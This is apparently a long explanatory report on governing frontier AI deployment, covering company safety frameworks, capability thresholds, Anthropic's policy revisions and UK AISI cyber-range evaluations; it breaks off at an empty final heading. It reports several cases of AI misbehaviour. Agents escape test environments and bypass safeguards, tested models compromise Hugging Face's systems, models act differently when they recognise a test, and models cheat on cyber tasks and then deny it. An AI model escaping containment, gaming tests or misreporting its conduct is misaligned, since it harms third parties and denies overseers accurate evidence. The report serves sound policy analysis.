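# Governance methods for the safe and efficient deployment of advanced AI

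## What deployment governance tries to achieve

Deployment governance is the set of rules, tests and institutions that companies and governments use to decide how and on what conditions an advanced AI model is put into use. It deals mostly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model's developer is the company that trains it, and a deployer is a company or public body that uses it in a product, service or workplace. Deployment covers use by the public, by selected customers and by the developer's own staff (internal deployment).

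Deployment governance is part of AI safety. The UK House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes this broader field as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI. Researchers still disagree about what those risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee translates this into up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those sums match the top of the OECD range, and the same arithmetic at the bottom gives about £12 billion a year. The estimates cover AI as a whole, so they don't measure how much any particular rule would protect or cost.

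As for the risks, the committee cites Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, who says rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. AI can find flaws in software, but that protects key services only if their operators can identify the affected systems and deploy fixes. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. The committee finds ten gaps in the UK's framework for dealing with these problems.

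### From the end of training to everyday use

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, in which the developer combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests. Some governance happens before this step, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but most starts once the model works well enough for someone to use.

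A model's first users are often the developer's own staff, and their use matters more than it once did. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers internal deployment under its own heading, which includes close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The main tool at this stage is the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks.

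Capability evaluations test what a model can do before it is released, especially whether it has abilities that could cause serious harm. A safety framework ties the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports the company's conclusion that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the company's framework called for stronger safeguards. Independent auditors can check this kind of evidence if the developer lets them see it.

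Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models illustrate the later steps. In June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a single model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps as evidence of safety grows. Governments can also intervene. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains...* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions government directives that led Anthropic to pull earlier models in the line.

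Other firms then build on the model. A retailer might commission a customer service chatbot that runs on a developer's model, and if the chatbot causes harm, someone has to be held responsible. Formal standards and liability law are important at this stage. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises UK law for giving large developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks.

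Governance continues after release because developers keep changing the models they have released. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a faster and cheaper version, along with verification programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos. An update can add abilities that earlier tests didn't cover, so the developer has to test again. Incident reports (notices to an authority or the public that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm) and monitoring of real use also provide evidence that no test before release could.

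### What "efficient" means

Deployment is efficient when it gives the greatest benefit net of expected harm, compliance cost and the cost of delay. In symbols, the aim is to choose the safeguards and the release date that make

B − H − C − D

as large as possible. B is the benefit that users, the developer and everyone else would draw from the model under those safeguards. H is expected harm: the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up. C is the cost of testing, documenting and protecting the model, and D is the benefit that people lose while they wait.

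Suppose another month of testing costs $5 million and forgoes $40 million of benefit, but lets the developer fix a flaw, cutting the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $100 million at a total cost of $45 million, so the extra month is worth it. If the accident would cost only $1 billion, expected harm falls by $10 million, and the developer should release now.

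H is the weakest term in the sum. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues note. There is also no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. So in practice nobody computes the formula, and it serves mainly as a reminder to consider all four terms. It also ignores who bears the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found the risks particularly acute for groups that are already minoritised, and few people would accept a breach of their rights because the national total was positive.

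Caution affects two of the terms, B and D. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but sometimes on harmless requests, each time at a small loss to the user. Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives cyber defenders a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage over attackers. If that is right, defenders lose part of the advantage every month they go without the best models.

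In February 2024 a House of Lords committee argued that a narrow focus on safety put the UK at risk of falling behind on AI, Tech Monitor reported. This surprised industry observers, because the government of the day had regulated little. But the committee also called for accredited standards and common auditing methods, partly to support adoption by business, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

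That request reflects the idea that distrust also holds back adoption. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, so distrust has plainly not kept ordinary users away. It may matter more to a hospital or a bank that has to answer for what its systems do.

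### Why developers may take too little care

If the developer in the invented testing example would pay for only a tenth of the accident, and would lose $20 million in sales by waiting, the month of testing would cost it $25 million and save it $10 million. It would therefore release the system without waiting, although society as a whole would gain from the wait. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, where the harm to victims never appears in the developer's accounts.

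In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards, inside an environment meant to isolate them. The models got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, which suffered part of the damage even though OpenAI had chosen how strong the isolation would be. The damage came from an internal test rather than customers' use of a product, which is a good reason to count internal use as deployment.

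Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that delays a model for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful rival, whose model may be released anyway. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure between countries, which may hesitate to slow their own industry if they think others will not. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI later said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage, according to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). So a firm will sometimes slow down alone, though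 OpenAI also has an interest in rules that would slow its rivals equally.

Competition is still not bad overall. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, all of which belong in B. But customers can easily see speed and price, and can hardly see how much care a developer takes.

A developer knows what data it used, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders mostly don't, and the developer may also have stronger models in-house than any it sells. Some of this information is hidden for legitimate reasons, to protect trade secrets and sometimes security. But if outsiders cannot tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, buyers won't pay more for careful testing and regulators won't know which firms to worry about. One response is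 to let outsiders assess the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from a secure environment on the company's premises.

These are reasons to expect too little care, but they don't prove that every developer takes too little. Concern for reputation and the threat of lawsuits encourage more care. A developer that fears bad headlines may even be too careful, since users bear much of the loss when it blocks a request.

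### The evidence dilemma

Governments still have to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime.

Rules based on computing power show how an early requirement can go wrong. Some governance schemes impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, on the theory that more computation means more ability. Training computation was a reasonable proxy for ability while models improved mainly through bigger training runs. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer as it answers, so a model trained with less computation than the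 threshold can now have the abilities that worried the rule's drafters.

HFW's briefing *AI in financial services* reports that in January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised financial regulators for a "wait-and-see approach" that it said was exposing the public and the financial system to harm. Major legislation also takes years to draft and pass. Waiting does not guarantee better evidence, because models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release.

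Acting late is worse when nobody can undo the decision to release a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its earlier models. A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The case for acting before the evidence is complete is therefore much stronger for open-weight releases than for a hosted chatbot. Bad rules can also be hard to remove, but a parliament can repeal them.

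OpenAI proposes to set agreed safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. This addresses only half of the dilemma, because early rules may fix the wrong requirements. Revision therefore also has to remove requirements that turn out to be useless, or compliance costs will keep growing. Learning from experience also requires information about incidents. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

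### Standards, incentives and evidence

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage divides the task of governing frontier AI into setting standards for safety and security, giving the leading developers incentives to follow them, and gathering evidence that they do.

Brundage defines a standard as a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". Food safety has limits on contaminants and aviation has required tests for aircraft, but AI has far fewer such standards. Deciding what is "enough" involves a trade-off between harm, cost and delay, so whoever writes the standard also decides, at least implicitly, what efficient deployment looks like.

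Incentives address externality and competition. Brundage would prefer the US federal government and the EU to agree on standards, fine violators, and reward honest reports of mistakes. Other pressures could supplement or replace fines, including procurement rules, investors' checks before large loans, insurers' criteria, consumer scorecards, or conditions on the import of advanced chips. He favors using several at once, since a company undeterred by its insurance premium may still fear a lawsuit. The drawback, which falls under C in the formula, is that a company may have to satisfy several overlapping sets of demands.

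Evidence deals with hidden information. A company can publish facts that others can check, such as a score on a public test, and give an independent assessor access to material it cannot publish. It can also protect whistleblowers. If staff can safely report a flagrant violation and nobody does, outsiders have some reason to believe there isn't one.

Brundage's list leaves out technical safety research, society's ability to absorb misuse and accidents, the sharing of information about incidents, and ways of identifying the leading developers, for example by tracking high-end computing hardware. He does not present it as complete, but it still helps show which part of a scheme is unfinished. He applies it to the EU's AI Act, where fines tied to a company's income supply the incentive and a code of practice is meant to supply the standards. The role of outside assessors in supplying the evidence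 was still in dispute when he wrote.

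## Company safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers wrote the first standards for frontier models themselves. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California, New York and the EU have now built them into law, so their exact wording matters to regulators too.

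### The if-then rule

A developer writes its safety framework before it has built the models that worry it, so it makes conditional commitments about future models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, describes what a complete set of these commitments would include, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

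The developer starts with a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. It then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator stands in for the danger, for example a model's score on a test of laboratory knowledge. A key control indicator stands in for the strength of a safeguard, for example the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. The rule joins them:

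*If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. If it can't, the developer stops development or deployment until it can.*

The developer also needs a risk model to justify each pair of thresholds by showing why a safeguard of that strength brings the remaining risk below the tolerance. The thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer that sets no risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk implicitly, through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders then have trouble judging whether that level is reasonable or noticing if it rises.

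### A biological example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model crosses when it can "significantly help" a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that cross this threshold. These include filters, controls on who can be exempted from them, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters).

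The filters work in layers, according to a 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls decide which users get which level of filtering. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, scan each request and then the answer as the main model writes it. A slower system reviews conversations afterwards, using a model that is cheap to run to pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, a response team patches newly discovered jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

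The policy doesn't quantify any of this, but an example with invented numbers shows how the parts should fit together. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that 100 people a year would seriously try to use the model for such an attack, and that without safeguards each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding because of the model. The yearly risk would then be roughly 10%, a hundred times what the company accepts. The control threshold is therefore 99%, the share of attempts the safeguards must stop to bring the risk down to 0.1%. If testers find that the safeguards stop only 95%, the remaining risk is about 0.5% a year, and the company has to hold the model back.

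Even if the filters are 99% effective, misuse by people who use the product accounts for all the risk the company is willing to accept. That leaves no room for the risk that a thief copies the weights and runs the model without filters, so the company needs better filters or a separate risk limit for theft. The answer also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, which nobody knows. If 1,000 people would try, the same filters leave ten times the risk.

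In practice, it has been hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. In cases like this, it has put the safeguards in place as a precaution, and it activated ASL-3 for relevant models in May 2025.

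That was a sensible way to handle the doubt, but it worked because Anthropic could, by its own account, implement the safeguards at reasonable cost. A company that is equally unsure whether its model has reached a threshold that would trigger a pause has a much stronger motive to conclude that the model falls just short.

On residual risk, Anthropic expects to be able to argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, though it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Where the invented example used a figure of 0.1%, Anthropic uses the word "significantly", which two reasonable people could read very differently.

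### How twelve frameworks score

Vague wording of this kind is common. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving each company a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, was 54%.

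| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who can object. Other industries developed these practices long ago, so AI companies could copy them without new science. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The highest achievable score is lowest for risk analysis, where some methods don't exist yet.

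Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet listed. All of them scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, so the if-then rule usually lacks a defined level of acceptable risk to start from. Plans for dealing with loss of control over an AI system mostly described research the company would like to do. For the most important decisions, such as whether to pause, the frameworks often let the company do what it considers "appropriate".

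The 54% figure is partial evidence against the complaint that stronger commitments are impractical, because every practice in the hypothetical framework is in at least one real company's written commitments. A single company still might not be able to adopt all of them at once.

The scores also depend on a demanding standard, taken from a risk management scheme by Campos and colleagues. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the study, so SaferAI is grading companies against an ideal it helped write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that the scoring involves subjective judgment.

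A more basic limit is that the study grades documents rather than conduct. A company could score well on promises it later breaks, while a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. The criteria mostly check whether a commitment is present and do little to measure how good it is. The study also dates from 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

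The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied model capabilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of required safeguards. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May 2025 version, still called the policy a "public commitment" that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model able to cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

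By then Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times. In October 2024 it admitted to lapses in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic elicitation techniques. It then lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

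Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments were weakening elsewhere in the industry too, and warned that without change logs and explanations, outsiders cannot tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding. Anthropic publishes both, so critics can at least examine and dispute its reasons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. It also separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

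For *novel* biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans differ widely from what it recommends for the industry. A model crosses this threshold when a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and so develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations on early detection. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at "SL4", a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to protect model weights from state-level attackers, but does not promise to reach SL4 by itself.

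Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method that matched all the participants in its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. The bounty pays outsiders to find them. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October. This is real progress on the safeguard in the biological example, though the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

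Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge a significant risk even when rival models make Anthropic's own contribution to it small. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

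Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, gave the Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report, and rewrote the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. It also restricted the fully unredacted reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200 employees. Version 3.4, of 8 July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

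### The dispute over pausing

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem created by competition. It argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic adds that some safeguards suggested by its higher levels may be impossible for any company to implement alone. RAND describes its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

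The argument is strongest for misuse. If Anthropic withdrew a model that helps with weapons and a rival sold a similar one without filters, an attacker would switch to the rival's model. The argument is weaker for accidents inside the company. OpenAI, for example, could have prevented its models' break-in at Hugging Face whatever its rivals were doing. A further problem is that every developer can use the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will ever stop.

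Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. If all the rivals at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which looks like the most likely one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

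In their assessment for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was the loss of the promise to pause. Keeping that promise would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and breaking it would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the looser commitments without the new transparency.

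However, Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could be so expensive. Williams and Freund concluded that honesty about these constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

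Critics reply that people understood the old policy as binding, and that Anthropic let them. Williams and Freund accept that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. The escape clause doesn't really answer the complaint. It made the promise conditional from the start, but a reader who saw the words "public commitment" in the summary had little reason to look for a footnote. If the old promise was weaker than it sounded, people will reasonably wonder whether the new ones are too.

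Williams and Freund also pointed out that a company that blames a collective action problem should push hard for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and limit how fast AI improves itself.

### Crossing the automated research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that speeds up AI development. A company could cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It could also cross it if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to cause further acceleration.

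Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a field that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Because the gains multiply, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the work each researcher does might fall well short of that.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

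On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But outsiders can't check the decision, because some of the forecasts behind it are confidential. It is also unclear what the decision triggers, since the promises to delay depend on a particular model being "highly capable".

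Under the policy, the company plans to respond to this threshold by doing ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work, testing its models' alignment systematically and publishing the findings for outside review. The plan doesn't include a pause, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and temporarily stopped general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei said the training delay was proactive and had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

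Like OpenAI's pause in training, this delay counts somewhat against the most pessimistic version of the collective action argument. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days his company adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that it barely merits comment, and compares the industry to a car near a cliff in thick fog, whose driver ought to stop.

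### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same if-then structure. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be included. OpenAI puts other concerns in a separate group for further research. The criteria keep the framework short and testable but leave out dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

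The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main criticism is that the sections on safeguards mostly omit how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which makes the framework a weak commitment. In SaferAI's terms, OpenAI lacks a proper threshold for controls to match its threshold for danger. That gap matters more now that Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

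In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. This separation may mean that a company's most ambitious promises are in the document that regulators are least able to enforce.

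Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, it added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews beyond public launches to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, a danger that Anthropic's automated research threshold also addresses.

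Both companies also allow for relaxing their commitments if their rivals are less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures itself against its rivals, standards across the industry could fall without any company breaking its own rules.

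## Testing capabilities before release

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. Developers and government institutes use capability evaluations to try to find out. Most of the published detail comes from cybersecurity, where testers can build a realistic target and see whether the model breaks in. Biological weapons capabilities are much harder to evaluate, because nobody can ethically run the full test.

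### From a feared harm to a score

Testers start with a harm, such as criminals using a model to break into a company's network. They can't measure that directly, so they choose tasks that need the same skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". AISI has 95 of these at four levels of difficulty, and two security firms helped build the advanced ones, according to The Decoder. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must chain many steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

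The choice of task limits what the result can show. A model might have every skill that the capture-the-flag tasks measure and still lose track of what it is doing halfway through a long attack. A cyber range tests the whole attack, but only on one network.

The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. Testers often work with the model's safeguards off, and they limit how much computing it may use on each attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* mentions a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some of AISI's estimates. A low limit saves money but can make a model fail a task it could otherwise complete. AISI found that raising the limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the field appears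 to advance.

Testers run each task several times and report the share of successes, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. On a cyber range, they can also count the steps the model completed. A program can check whether the model found the flag, but not whether it did so by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI checked for cheating on cyber tasks in July 2026 had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. So testers also have to check the record of what the model did, which can be very long.

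A success rate of 70% means little without a comparison. If a novice with a search engine and free hacking tools would get equally far, releasing the model adds little risk. AISI compares models with human experts by estimating a "time horizon", the length of task (in expert working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this measure doubles every 4.7 months, down from the institute's estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Over a year, the time horizon would grow almost threefold at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one, but two models then exceeded both trends.

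The last and weakest step is to infer real-world risk from a capability score. That risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how well the victims defend themselves and whether the model's safeguards hold, none of which the score measures.

### A worked example: Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) presented results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately plant a way in, so a model has to find its own. AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency.

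GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, never solved it.

Results from spring 2026 show how quickly models' cyber capabilities have improved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to solve The Last Ones. It also solved 73% of the expert capture-the-flag tasks, and no model could complete any of these before April 2025. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes AISI's test of a newer version a month later.

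| Model | Range | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With so few attempts, some of these differences could be luck. Chance alone could easily produce the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because GPT-6.2 Astra would have less than a 5% chance of solving the range twelve times in a row if its true success rate were below about 78%.

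GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security team was watching the simulated network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The public version also has safeguards that AISI's version lacked. The test therefore shows that the model can attack a fairly secure network without human help, but not that a customer could use the product to break into a real company that is watching for intruders.

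The NCSC nevertheless says that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That seems right, because the safeguards on OpenAI's servers offer only temporary protection. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, in the first half of 2027 anyone may be able to download a model with Astra's abilities and remove its safeguards.

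### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

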